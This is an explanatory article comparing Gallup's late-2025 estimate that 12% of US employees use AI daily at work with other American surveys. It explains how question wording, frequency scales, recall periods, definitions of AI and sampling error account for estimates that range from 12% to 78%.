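# Gallup's 12% Daily AI Use at Work and How It Compares with Other US Surveys

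## What Gallup found in autumn 2025 and how it asked

Since 2023, the American polling company Gallup has asked US employees how often they use artificial intelligence (AI) in their jobs. In the autumn 2025 round, published in January 2026, 12% said they used AI at work every day and 26% said they used it at least a few times a week, according to Gallup's *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4*, by Kemp. The share using it at least a few times a year was 46%, according to *Employee-leader AI use gap persists* in Becker's Hospital Review, and 49% said they never used it. The three shares for use had risen to 16%, 32% and 53% by August 2026, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page, but the autumn 2025 round is the one that coincides with several other American surveys.

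Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, which draws on questions Gallup asked earlier in 2025, reports that more than six in ten employees who used AI in their role used chatbots or virtual assistants, 36% used writing and editing tools, and 14% used coding assistants. Employees most commonly used AI to pull information together (42% of users) and come up with ideas (41%).

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board note, links the speed of workplace AI adoption to questions about productivity and employment, the sustainability of the huge investments in AI companies, and the exposure of particular industries. Surveys from autumn 2025 put AI use at work or in business anywhere from 18% to 78%, and Gallup's 12% for daily use is lower than any of these figures. Much of the gap arises because the surveys differ in how often a person must use AI to count as a user,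 the period they ask about, which technologies they include, and whether they count people or businesses.

### Three levels from one question

Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their jobs. They can answer that they never use it, or that they use it daily or a few times a week, month or year. From the answers, it defines three levels of use, which are daily, frequent (a few times a week or more), and any (a few times a year or more). Gallup calls people with any use "total users".

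Each level includes the one before it. A paralegal who uses a chatbot every morning counts in all three levels, while a colleague who uses one on Tuesdays and Thursdays counts only in the frequent and any-use levels. Adding 12%, 26% and 46% would count the paralegal three times.

Of every 100 employees, 12 use AI daily. By subtraction, another 14 use it a few times a week and another 20 use it less often. The last group includes both someone who drafts a report with a chatbot every other week and someone who has tried one three times since January.

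Any use and "never" add up to 95%, which leaves about one employee in twenty in neither group. Rounding could shift that by a point in either direction but can't remove it. The most likely explanation is the wording of the levels, since someone who used AI once and didn't go back uses it less than "a few times a year" but can't truthfully answer "never". People who skip a question or don't know the answer would also fall outside both groups. Subtracting the 46% who use AI from 100% therefore overstates the share who never use it by about five points.

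In Gallup's survey, 46% of American employees said they use AI at work and 49% said they never do, so "nearly half" describes either group. Two accounts of the survey, written in the same week, applied the phrase differently. Writing for the Associated Press, O'Brien and Sanders (2026), in *Meet a 70-year-old Home Depot store associate who uses AI*, applied it to employees who use AI, compared that share with the 21% who had used AI at least occasionally in 2023, and called the pace of adoption remarkable. Kemp applied it to the 49% who never use AI and described overall adoption as apparently slowing.

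Gallup's figures also show that 74% of employees do not use AI at work even a few times a week, and 88% do not use it daily. Among the 46% who use it at all, about a quarter (12 out of 46) use it daily and more than four in ten (20 out of 46) use it less than a few times a week. A reader who takes 46% to be the share of employees who use AI daily would overestimate that group almost fourfold.

### Where the daily users work

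The 12% is an average across industries with very different rates of AI use. In technology, 31% of employees use AI daily, compared with 10% in retail. The gap is larger in percentage points for frequent use (57% in technology and 19% in retail) and for any use (77% and 33%).

Some industries differ much more in any use of AI than in daily use. In professional services, 62% of employees use AI at least a few times a year, compared with the 41% that Becker's Hospital Review gives for healthcare, but the daily figures are 16% and 13%. Healthcare is below the national average on any use and roughly matches it on daily use, which suggests that the people there who have taken up AI use it fairly intensively, while professional services has many occasional users. Any use is also high in finance (64%) and in colleges and universities (63%), and it is 56% in schools.

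Retail's 10% includes some people whose employers never asked them to use AI. O'Brien and Sanders spoke to Gene Walinski, a 70-year-old store associate in the electrical department of a Home Depot in Florida, who consults an AI assistant on his own phone about once an hour to answer customers' questions. The company neither asked him to do this nor tried to stop him. He would count as a daily user on Gallup's scale, in the same category as a programmer who uses AI every day.

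AI use divides more neatly by type of job than by industry. Gallup calls a job remote-capable if a person could reasonably do it remotely, so an accountant who commutes every day still has a remote-capable job. Among employees in these jobs, 19% use AI daily, 40% frequently and 66% at least a few times a year. Among other employees, the figures are 7%, 17% and 32%.

Comparing those six numbers with the national averages also gives the share of employees in remote-capable jobs. Daily use is 19% in those jobs and 7% in others, so remote-capable jobs must make up about two-fifths of the total for the average to be 12%. The frequent-use and any-use figures imply nearly the same proportion. These two-fifths of employees therefore account for about two-thirds of daily users. The remaining third work in shops, hospital wards, factories and other places where people can't do their jobs from a laptop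 at home.

AI use also rises with rank. Frequent use is 44% among leaders, 30% among managers and 23% among individual contributors, meaning employees who manage nobody. For any use, the figures are 69%, 55% and 40%. Kemp attributes part of the difference to leaders being more likely to hold office-based jobs, where AI tools are easy to apply. That seems right, and it means we can't tell from these figures how much seniority itself contributes. But a leader who judges by other leaders will overestimate how common AI use is.

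### How Gallup reached these people

Gallup's 12% is a share of adults aged 18 and over who work full time or part time for organizations in the United States, not of all US adults. In September 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 61% of US adults were working for pay, 47% full time and 14% part time. If Gallup's rate held for all of those workers, about 7% of US adults would use AI daily at work.

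Between 30 October and 13 November 2025, 22,368 employed adults filled in Gallup's web questionnaire. All of them belonged to the Gallup Panel, a standing group of people who have agreed to take surveys from time to time. With a panel, Gallup doesn't have to find thousands of new people for each survey, so it can reach a large sample within two weeks.

Gallup started its panel in 2004 and keeps about 100,000 members. It recruits them by dialing random telephone numbers and writing to random addresses, and nobody can join without an invitation. That makes it a probability-based panel. In an opt-in panel, people volunteer, often after seeing an advertisement, and the pollster doesn't know each person's chance of being included. Gallup describes that chance as key to sampling and weighting.

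Although Gallup invites people at random, those who accept are not a random sample. Gallup (2022) put its typical recruitment rate at about 10% and said that roughly 40% of the members it approaches complete a typical 15-minute survey that stays open for a week. At those rates, about 4 in every 100 people initially selected would answer a particular survey. Some members also drop out, and the rates are higher among those under 30, those with a high school education or less, Black and Hispanic members, and Spanish speakers.

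Gallup corrects what it can by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population. In a made-up example, graduates are 60% of the people who answer a survey but only 40% of the population, and 18% of graduates and 8% of everyone else use AI daily. A raw count would give 14%. A pollster who knows the true proportions gives each graduate a weight of two-thirds (40 divided by 60) and everyone else one and a half (60 divided by 40), which lowers the estimate to 12%.

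Gallup weights its sample in two stages. It first gives each person a base weight that reflects their chance of being selected for the panel and for the particular survey. It then adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region. This technique, called raking, corrects one trait at a time and repeats the cycle until all the traits match their targets. The targets come from the Current Population Survey, the government's large monthly household survey and the source of the official unemployment rate.

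Weights correct only for the traits on that list, which doesn't include fondness for technology. If 35-year-old graduates who answer web surveys use more AI than those who ignore them, the result will be too high, and adjusting for age or education won't correct it.

Gallup ran the AI survey only on the web, which adds a little to this worry. It can reach about 80,000 of its panel members by email and the others by mail or telephone. In its 2022 account, Gallup noted that covering people without internet access is especially important when the topic may be related to internet use, as AI use plainly is. Any resulting error probably raises Gallup's figure, but it is probably small because employed adults are more likely to be online than the retired people who make up a good part of any panel of adults.

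### How far chance could move the figure

Even a perfectly random sample would miss the true figure by some amount, simply because a different draw would have brought in different people. This is sampling error, and for a simple random sample there is a standard formula for it. Write p for the share who gave an answer and n for the number of people in the sample. In 95 samples out of 100, the result will lie within

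1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

of the true share. For daily use, p is 0.12 and n is 22,368. Multiplying 0.12 by 0.88 gives 0.1056, dividing by 22,368 gives about 0.0000047, and the square root of that is about 0.0022. Multiplied by 1.96, the margin comes to 0.0043, or about 0.4 percentage points either way. On this reckoning the true share of daily users lies between about 11.6% and 12.4%.

The simple formula somewhat understates the margin of error for a weighted survey. When some people's answers count for more than others', the sample behaves as if it were smaller than it is. For Pew Research Center's survey of 8,750 adults, the formula gives a margin of at most 1.05 points, but Pew published a margin of 1.4 points, a third larger. If Gallup's weights have a similar effect, the margin on the 12% grows from 0.4 to about 0.6 points.

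That fits the margin O'Brien and Sanders give, which is plus or minus 1 point for all respondents. A margin of that kind normally refers to a result near 50%, where the margin is largest. For a sample of Gallup's size, that maximum is 0.7 points before allowing for weighting and about 0.9 after. Applying the full published point to the 12% figure for daily use gives a conservative range of 11% to 13%.

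The same arithmetic applies to changes between surveys. In August 2025, when Gallup surveyed 23,068 employees, 10% used AI daily and 45% used it at least a few times a year ("any use"). With two samples this large, and with the allowance for weighting, chance alone would seldom change daily use by more than about 0.8 points. The rise from 10% to 12% is larger than that, even allowing for rounding. For any use, the threshold is about 1.2 points, so the rise from 45% to 46% could be due to chance, and Kemp's description of it as "flat" is the better one. Becker's Hospital Review reported that all the measures were up on the previous quarter. That is true of the published percentages, but the samples are too small to confirm it for every measure.

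Subgroups have wider margins of error because they contain fewer people. If 1,000 of the respondents worked in technology, the margin on that industry's 31% would be about 3 points by the simple formula and closer to 4 with weighting. Sampling error of that size could not explain the 21-point gap between technology and retail, but it could explain healthcare's one-point lead over the national figure for daily use.

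Sampling error does not include the effects of question wording or of missing the people who never join a panel. Gallup warns in its method statement that question wording and practical difficulties can also introduce error or bias. A larger sample does not reduce these errors.

### The other estimates from the same months

Several other organizations asked Americans about AI at work in the last months of 2025. Three of them surveyed individuals:

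- The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), a quarterly academic survey of adults aged 18 to 64, asks about generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio or video in response to prompts.
- The Survey of Household Economics and Decisionmaking (SHED) is the yearly household survey behind the Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality*.
- The Survey of Consumer Expectations (SCE) is the New York Fed's household survey, and its AI results appear in Liberty Street Economics' *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026).

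Two more surveys question businesses. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) counts each business once. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU) asks executives about their companies and weights the answers by number of employees, so its results approximate the share of workers whose employer uses AI, whether or not those workers use it themselves. The SBU also has a separate figure for large language models, the systems that power chatbots.

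| Estimate | Survey and month (2025) | What the figure covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | Gallup, Oct–Nov | Employees using AI daily | Kemp |
| 12% | RPS, Nov | Workers using generative AI every day last week | Allen |
| 18% | BTOS, Dec | Businesses using AI | Allen |
| 25% | SHED, Oct | Workers using generative AI in the past month | Federal Reserve |
| 26% | Gallup, Oct–Nov | Employees using AI a few times a week or more | Kemp |
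| 35% | RPS, Nov | Workers using generative AI at least once last week | Allen |
| 39% | SCE, Nov | Workers using AI tools in the past twelve months | Liberty Street Economics |
| 41% | RPS, Nov | Workers using generative AI for their job at all | Allen |
| 46% | Gallup, Oct–Nov | Employees using AI a few times a year or more | Becker's Hospital Review |
| 54% | SBU, Nov | Workers at businesses using large language models | Allen |
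| 78% | SBU, Nov | Workers at businesses using AI | Allen |

Sampling error can't explain a spread this wide. The SBU has by far the smallest sample of the surveys whose size Allen gives, with 1,032 responses, and the simple formula gives its 78% figure a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Weighting by employment makes the true margin larger, but even a margin three times as large would cover only a small part of the 60 points between the SBU's figure and the Census Bureau's 18%.

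The disagreement was not new. Crane, Green and Soto (2025), in *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace*, had already reviewed the available surveys for the Federal Reserve Board. By Allen's count they examined 16, and the estimates of AI use at work as of mid-2024 ran from about 5% to 40%. They concluded that differences in measurement explained part of the spread, and they gave more weight to the fast growth in use that all the surveys with data over time showed.

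In their review, surveys of workers gave rates between 20% and 40%, while surveys of businesses varied more, from 5% to about 40%. The business surveys also disagreed more in autumn 2025. The broadest estimates from Gallup, the RPS and the SCE fall between 39% and 46%, whereas the two business surveys' figures for AI in general are 60 points apart.

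## How the frequency threshold and the recall period change the figure

The RPS is the easiest survey from the same period to compare with Gallup's, because both ask workers about their own use and measure daily use. The table below compares the November 2025 RPS results, as Allen reports them, with Gallup's.

The RPS and Gallup surveys were also close in time. The RPS collects its answers within two weeks (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, 2026). One of those weeks coincides with the reference week of the Current Population Survey, which is normally the week containing the 12th of the month. Gallup finished its interviews on 13 November.

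| Level | Gallup | RPS |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 12% (daily) | 12% (every workday last week) |
| Middle | 26% (a few times a week or more) | 35% (at least once last week) |
| Broadest | 46% (a few times a year or more) | 41% (uses it for the job) |

The RPS figure is nine points higher in the middle of the table and five points lower at the bottom. This suggests that much of the difference comes from the questions, since a survey that had simply reached keener AI users would have higher figures at every level.

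### What the RPS asks

The economists who run the RPS wanted to compare generative AI with the personal computer, so they copied a government question from 1984, which asked workers whether they used a computer for their job. In their version, which Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) set out in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the survey defines generative AI, names ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and asks employed people:

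"Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

The question is yes-or-no and has no recall period or minimum frequency, so each respondent decides how much use counts as a yes.

People who say yes then answer a question about the previous week. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Use Last Week Outside of Work* gives the wording for private use as "Did you use Generative AI outside your job LAST WEEK?" The work version replaces "outside your job" with "for your job". People who used it last week then say whether they did so on one workday, more than one, or every workday, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, a page in the St. Louis Fed's public database. Those who did not use it last week answer a question about the last four weeks.

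A "daily" user in the RPS is someone who used generative AI every day they worked in one particular week. A part-timer who worked Monday and Tuesday and used a chatbot on both days counts as a daily user, but a full-timer who used one from Monday to Thursday and worked Friday without one does not.

The RPS also uses the number of days and hours each person worked to estimate the share of working time that involves AI. For example, someone who worked 40 hours over five days might have used AI on "more than one" of those days, but not all five, for between 15 minutes and an hour each day. That means two to four days of use, or between half an hour and four hours in total. The midpoint is 2.25 hours, about 6% of the work week. The share of work time is much lower than the share of workers who use AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI in the past week, but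 only 6.3% of work hours involved it, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*.

The order of the questions also affects the result. Until the summer of 2025, the RPS first asked people whether they had heard of generative AI and skipped the remaining AI questions for those who said no. In August 2025 it randomly assigned respondents to the old order or to a new one that asked about use first. Under the old order 79.6% said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% under the new one, according to the online appendix to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. Bick, Blandin and Deming suspect that some people denied having heard of it because they guessed that this would let them skip further questions. They adjusted their 2024 results to match the new order, which raised reported use by five or six points, as much as the whole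 gap between Gallup and the RPS on the broadest measure.

### Two routes to 12%

Each round of the RPS includes roughly 3,500 workers, which gives its 12% a margin of error of about 1.1 points by the formula for a simple random sample. The match with Gallup is as close as could be expected, but it is partly a coincidence because the two surveys measure daily use differently.

Gallup asks about a habit, and people who describe themselves as daily users miss some days. If each of them used AI on 95% of workdays, and the misses fell at random, the chance of using it on all five days of a week would be 0.95^5, or 77%. On that assumption, 12% of workers with a daily habit would yield only about 9% who used AI on every workday of a given week. Some of the shortfall is made up by part-timers, who work fewer days, and by people who normally use AI three times a week but happened to use it every workday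 that week.

The daily figure can also differ between surveys even when the weekly figure is nearly the same. In December 2024, Bick and colleagues put their questions into another online survey, the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes. In that survey, 23.8% of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, close to the 22.9% in the RPS rounds of August and November 2024. But only 6.6% had used it every workday, compared with 9.0% in the RPS. With several thousand workers in each survey, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. It is therefore safe to read the two 12% figures as "about one worker in eight", but their exact agreement deserves less weight.

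### From a usual frequency to a particular week

The middle row of the table compares Gallup's measure of habitual use with the RPS measure of any use in a single week. Someone who uses AI three times a month falls short of Gallup's "a few times a week", but in many weeks will have used it at least once and so will count in the RPS figure.

Suppose a person uses AI at a steady average rate of r times a week, and that each use is independent of the others. The number of uses in a week then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that happen at random at a constant average rate. Under that model the chance of no use in a week is e^(−r), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one use is therefore

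1 − e^(−r)

At three times a week, r is 3 and the chance is 95%. At three times a month, r is 3 divided by 4.33 (the number of weeks in a month), or 0.69, and the chance is 50%. At three times a year, r is 3 divided by 52, or 0.06, and the chance is 6%.

The table below applies this to Gallup's results. The published shares put 20% of employees below "a few times a week" without dividing them between "a few times a month" and "a few times a year", so the table assumes 12% and 8%, respectively. It also counts "a few" as three and assumes that daily users use AI five times a week.

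| Usual frequency | Share of employees | Chance of use in a given week | Points added to last-week use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 12% | 99% | 11.9 |
| A few times a week | 14% | 95% | 13.3 |
| A few times a month | 12% (assumed) | 50% | 6.0 |
| A few times a year | 8% (assumed) | 6% | 0.4 |
| All users | 46% | | about 32 |

If Gallup had asked the same employees whether they had used AI at least once last week, the figure would have been about 32% instead of 26%. The difference in the question therefore accounts for about six of the nine points between the surveys. Nearly all of the increase comes from people who use AI a few times a month, half of whom use it in any given week.

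The prediction depends somewhat on the assumed split of the 20% between people who use AI a few times a month and people who use it a few times a year. An even split gives 31%. Putting all of them in the first group gives 35%, the same as the RPS, and putting all of them in the second gives 26%.

The formula also assumes that people spread their use at random, which few people do. An accountant who uses a chatbot only in the last week of each month, three times, has a 23% chance of having used it in a given week, less than half of what the formula gives. If everyone in the "few times a month" group behaved like that, the prediction would drop to 28%. Regular habits raise the chance instead. Someone who uses AI every Monday has a 100% chance of having used it last week, whereas the formula gives 63% for an average of once a week.

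### What people mean by "a few times"

Someone who uses AI at work once a week has no obvious place on Gallup's scale, which has no option between "a few times a week" and "a few times a month". Verasight's *More than half of Americans never use AI at work* reports a January 2024 poll of 1,000 adults that offered both "several times a week" and "once a week". In that poll, 16% chose the first and 12% chose the second. The results are too old to show how much people use AI now, and the question also covered previous workplaces, but they show that weekly use is a common answer when a survey offers it.

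Gallup respondents who use AI once a week have to round up or down. Weekly use amounts to four or five times a month, which is closest to "a few times a month", so most of them probably choose that. If 5 of the 12 percentage points in that group were people who reliably used AI every week, the predicted share who used it in the last week would rise from 32% to 34%, which is within sampling error of the RPS's 35%.

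"A few" can mean two to one person and four or five to another. Reading it as two throughout the table lowers the prediction to 29%, and reading it as four raises it to 33%. A question about last week avoids this problem because people only have to remember whether they used AI, and a count of days is more precise still.

The RPS has published such a count, though for a year earlier. Bick and colleagues report that in November 2024, 9.1% of workers had used generative AI on every workday of the previous week, 9.6% on more than one day but not all, and 7.7% on only one day. Together these groups make up the last-week figure of 26.4%, which would fall to 18.7% if one-day users were excluded.

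If the same proportions held in November 2025, the 23% of workers who had used AI on some but not all workdays would divide into about 13% who used it on several days and 10% who used it on one. Adding the 13% to the 12% who used it every day gives 25%, close to Gallup's 26% for use a few times a week or more. This estimate assumes only that the split between one day and several days had not changed much in a year. It requires no assumption about randomness, so it is the better evidence that the two surveys also agree on intermediate frequencies of use.

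In the same 2024 round, 66% of those who used generative AI every workday spent at least an hour a day on it, while 79% of those who used it on only one day spent less than an hour. Lowering the threshold from "a few times a week" to "at least once last week" mostly adds people who used AI for a small part of one day.

### Why a twelve-month question finds fewer users

A longer recall period should count more people as users. Someone who uses AI three times a year on average has a 6% chance of using it in a given week, but a 95% chance of using it at least once in a year. By the same calculation, a question about the past twelve months should include almost all of Gallup's 46%.

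In the New York Fed's November 2025 SCE, 39% of employed respondents were using AI tools in their current job or had used them in their jobs in the last twelve months, according to Liberty Street Economics. That is seven points below Gallup's any-use figure and slightly below the RPS's 41%, even though the RPS question specifies no period.

Chance does not explain a gap of seven points, since the margin of error on the SCE's figure would be about 3.4 points by the simple formula even if only 800 workers had answered. The make-up of the sample could matter more, because AI use varied widely between groups in the SCE. Among college graduates, 58.7% had used AI tools at work, compared with 22.9% of those without a degree, and the share rose from 15.9% of workers earning under $50,000 to 66.3% of those earning over $200,000. Even so, changing the proportion of graduates by five percentage points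 would move the total by less than two points. The balance of full-time and part-time workers also looks normal. In the SCE, 42.7% of full-time workers and 24.7% of part-time workers had used AI, and applying those rates to the mix that Pew Research Center found two months earlier gives 38.6%.

Forgetting is a more likely explanation. People remember routines and striking events, but three short exchanges with a chatbot spread over a year are easy to forget. The longer the recall period, the more of these exchanges people forget, and those who forget all of them report that they never use AI. This lowers the twelve-month figure but barely affects the daily figure, since hardly anyone forgets something they do every day.

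A short recall period can cause an error in the opposite direction, because people often remember an event as more recent than it was. Survey researchers call this telescoping. Someone who used a chatbot ten days ago may report using it within the last week. This could partly explain why the RPS figure is three points higher than the prediction from Gallup's groups.

The form of the question probably matters at least as much as memory. Gallup's scale has an option for using AI a few times a year, so an employee who has tried it three times can choose that option without claiming to be a regular user. In the SCE and the RPS, the same employee has to decide whether three attempts count as "using AI tools" or as using generative AI "for your job", and many would reasonably say no.

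The RPS results fit this explanation. In that survey, 40.7% of workers said they used generative AI for their job and 35.2% had used it in the previous week, so 5.5% said yes but had not used it that week. The calculation from Gallup's groups puts the equivalent share at 14% of employees. A plain "do you use" question therefore seems to miss more than half of the occasional users that a frequency scale picks up. This also explains how the RPS can be higher than Gallup on weekly use but lower on any use.

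Limited access to AI at work may have lowered the SCE's figure a little further. Among employed respondents, 37% said their workplace did not offer AI tools and another 11% said their employer prohibited them. People who break an employer's rule have a reason not to report it, and those who use AI on a private phone at work may not think of it as using AI tools in the job. The SCE seems to have counted less skilled users too, since 19% of those who had used AI tools in their current workplace said they were still learning and that tasks took them longer as a result.

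The recall period cannot explain every difference between the surveys. The Federal Reserve's SHED put use in the past month at 25%, ten points below the RPS figure for a single week. A month includes the week before the interview, so if the surveys differed only in their recall periods, the SHED figure would be higher.

### A check from the Census Bureau

The Census Bureau's March 2026 Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey asked about both a broad kind of use and use in the previous week. It gave workers a list of 11 tasks rather than asking a general question about AI. According to the Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 55% had used AI on the job for at least one of these tasks. The most common was searching for information or technical help (37%), followed by writing and generating ideas (32% each).

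Of those users, 24% had used AI every day in the last week, 46% on at least one day but not every day, and 30% not at all. Multiplying these figures by 55% gives shares of all workers, which can be compared with the other surveys. About 13% of workers had used AI every day and 25% on some days, so about 39% had used it at least once that week. About 17% had used it for one of the tasks but not that week.

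The daily figure again matches Gallup's, which was 13% in February 2026, according to *AI at Work, Quantified*, an article on that round of the survey. Gallup found that 28% used AI at least a few times a week. That is well below the Census Bureau's 39% for at least one day last week, as expected given Gallup's higher threshold. The RPS's last-week figure was 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

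The surveys differ widely only on the broadest measure, any use. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* puts the RPS figure at 43% in the first quarter of 2026, 12 points below the Census Bureau's 55%. The Census Bureau's list of tasks helps people remember using AI. Someone who would say no to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" may recall asking a chatbot for technical help once they see it on the list. The Census Bureau also used a wider definition of AI, which included voice recognition, and this must have added some users. But neither the list nor the definition changed the last-week figure much, so the extra people were mainly occasional users.

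This also affects the share of AI users who use it daily, a statistic that is less solid than it looks. In November 2025 it was 29% in the RPS (12 out of 41) and 26% in Gallup's survey (12 out of 46), and in March 2026 it was 24% in the Census Bureau's. The share of workers who used AI daily was 12% or 13% in all three surveys. The percentage among AI users fell because each survey counted more occasional users than the one before it, not because AI users were becoming less committed. Allen also cites a figure of 33% for December 2025, from Hartley and colleagues, which is likewise a share of generative AI users only.

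### Comparing the same month

Allen's note also shows how a difference in dates can look like a difference in method. It cites a Gallup figure of 8% as context for the RPS's 12% for daily use. The RPS figure is one and a half times Gallup's, and a reader could easily attribute the gap to the RPS's online sample or its count of workdays.

But Gallup's 8% came from the middle of 2025, as Allen states, and by November its figure was also 12%. At that pace, two surveys with identical questions would differ by about two points if they ran three months apart.

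## What counts as AI, and what counts as using it

Gallup also asks about AI in general, while the RPS asks only about generative AI and gives a definition with three examples. Everyone who uses generative AI uses AI, so if nothing else differed, Gallup's figures would be at least as high as the RPS's at every level of use. In autumn 2025, Gallup's figure was higher only for the share of people who used AI at all.

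### How much the word "generative" leaves out

A stock controller orders supplies every morning with software that forecasts demand. If she knows that the software contains AI, Gallup counts her as a daily user, but the RPS does not count her as a user because forecasting software is not generative AI.

Few employees seem to be in her position. In 2025, AI users most often told Gallup that they used chatbots and virtual assistants, writing and editing tools, and coding assistants, all largely generative. Fewer used data science and analytics tools, which often are not generative. According to Kemp, 18% of frequent users and 8% of less frequent users used them. These groups were 19% and 21% of employees in the second quarter of 2025, so about 5% of all employees used AI of this kind (0.18 × 19 + 0.08 × 21 = 5.1). Many of them probably used a chatbot too, which would make them users in the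 RPS as well.

Narrowing the question further, to chatbots alone, also excludes few people. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work in February 2026. The RPS figure for generative AI in the same quarter was 43%. Part of the five-point gap comes from age, since Pew's figure includes workers over 64 and the RPS figure does not, and about three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use a chatbot.

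In surveys of workers, asking about "AI" rather than "generative AI" changes the result by a few percentage points. The choice matters far more in surveys of businesses, where the SBU's figure drops from 78% for AI to 54% for large language models.

### Definitions on paper

Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 report from the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organization, puts defining AI first among the difficulties of measurement. A definition that is too vague, too broad or too narrow overstates or understates use, and respondents may not understand a highly technical one.

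His appendix collects definitions from several surveys. The Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey defined AI as a branch of computer science and engineering "devoted to making machines intelligent". A longer version of the definition listed speech recognition, machine vision and machine learning, with sales forecasts and website recommendations as examples. A supplement to the BTOS in 2023 and 2024 also listed data analytics, which could cover a good deal of ordinary office software.

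The Census Bureau wrote a new supplement for 2025 and 2026 that defines generative AI. The definition resembles the one in the RPS, but it mentions code as well as text and images, and its examples include GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. A programmer whose only AI tool is a coding assistant would see immediately that this definition covers it. None of the three examples in the RPS is a coding assistant, so there she would have to infer that code is a kind of text and that her tool counts.

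### AI that people use without knowing it

No survey wording can count people who don't know they are using AI. Goldschlag lists this as his second difficulty. Specialized software may contain machine learning that its users don't notice, in which case their answers understate how far AI has spread. Bick and colleagues make the same point about the RPS. Typing a prompt into ChatGPT is an obvious use of generative AI, but respondents may not think of a program that suggests the end of a sentence, so the researchers treat their estimates as a lower bound.

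Gallup (2025), in a study with Telescope, found that nearly all Americans regularly use products that contain AI, such as virtual assistants and navigation, and that almost two-thirds don't realize they are doing so. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* reports that about 99% use at least one such product each week and 36% realize that the products use AI.

Those are consumer products, so they can't be used to calculate a workplace rate. They do suggest that if a survey counted every use, noticed or not, almost anyone with a computer or a phone at work would be a daily user. A figure close to 100% wouldn't help identify who has changed how they work. Knowing use is a better measure of that, even though it understates how widely AI is present.

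Respondents who are unsure whether a tool contains AI probably lower the figures as well. In May 2025 Gallup asked employees whether their organization had implemented AI and offered only yes and no; 44% said yes and 56% said no. In August it added a "don't know" option, which 23% chose, and the other answers fell to 37% and 40%. If little else had changed in those three months, people who didn't know had been guessing "no" about twice as often as "yes". Unsure employees may well lean the same way when asked about their own use.

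Adding a "not sure" option does not solve this, because people who don't know that a program contains AI have no reason to choose that option. When Pew Research Center asked workers how much of their work involved AI, only 3% chose "not sure".

### What people have in mind

Gallup's general question leaves employees to decide what AI is. Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 adults to name, in their own words, the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI or language models (6%). Only 3% named search engines and 2% virtual assistants.

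Many employees probably answer Gallup's question as though it were about chatbots, because those come to mind first, even though they would count other things as AI too. This would help explain why the two surveys agree as well as they do. The stock controller might answer "never" in both surveys, and so might someone who pictures a robot, even after spending an hour with a writing assistant.

In the same survey, 66% of adults said their impression was that they interact with AI several times a week or more, but only 34% used a chatbot that often. The figures for at least once a day were 51% and 24%. The same people answered both questions in the same week. The questions cover life outside work, where people encounter AI in shops, phones and social media without having decided to use it, and "interact with" is a looser phrase than "use". The difference should be smaller at work, where Gallup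 asks about use in a person's role.

Another difficulty Goldschlag identifies is that people's idea of AI can change while a question stays the same. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared, 56% of adults told Pew that they interacted with AI at least several times a week. By February 2024 the share had dropped to 49%, although ChatGPT had been gaining users. Americans probably weren't encountering less AI. They may have begun to use the word for chatbots and stopped counting other things, although a change in the earlier questions could also have affected their answers.

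Search engines are the hardest case to classify. Many now put an AI-written answer above their results, and 60% of adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they read these summaries, while another 10% were not sure. Since 49% use chatbots, at least 11% of adults read the summaries but don't use chatbots. A buyer who looks up a part number at work and reads the summary has used text that AI produced in response to a query, which fits the RPS definition, but she will report it only if she thinks of a search as a prompt. She faces the same decision with Gallup's question, whereas the Federal Reserve's SHED instructs respondents to leave out search results.

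A definition doesn't stop people from counting too much, either. In the RPS, 56% of shuttle drivers and chauffeurs said they used generative AI for their job, while Bick and colleagues would expect 30% based on how well the technology suits the occupation's tasks. They suggest that generative AI can easily help with directions, but some drivers may have counted their navigation app, which may contain AI without being generative. The gap could also be due to chance, since the study includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, for which the margin of error would be more than 20 points. If people do count tools like navigation apps, the RPS figures are not strictly a lower bound.

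### How much of the work

Even people who agree on what AI is can disagree on what counts as using it. In September 2025, 21% of American workers said at least some of their work was done with AI, according to Pew Research Center's *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job* (2025). That is less than half the 45% Gallup found for any use in August.

The result comes from 5,010 workers on a probability-based panel who had one job or a main job. Pew Research Center first told them that AI can collect data, make decisions and complete tasks at work, and that both employers and workers can use it. It then asked how much they had "heard or read about the use of AI in the workplace". Those who answered "nothing at all" skipped the next question, which asked the others to consider their tasks at work and say how much of that work was "done with AI".

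| Answer | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| All | less than 0.5% |
| Most | 2% |
| Some | 19% |
| Not much | 27% |
| None | 38% |
| Not sure | 3% |
| Had heard nothing about AI at work, so not asked | 12% |

Pew's 21% is the sum of the first three rows, and the next two add up to the 65% who say AI does "not much" or none of their work. An office manager who asks a chatbot to improve a job advertisement four times a year would count on Gallup's scale as using AI a few times a year, which puts her among the 46% in autumn 2025. In Pew's survey, her accurate answer would be "not much", which puts her in the 65%.

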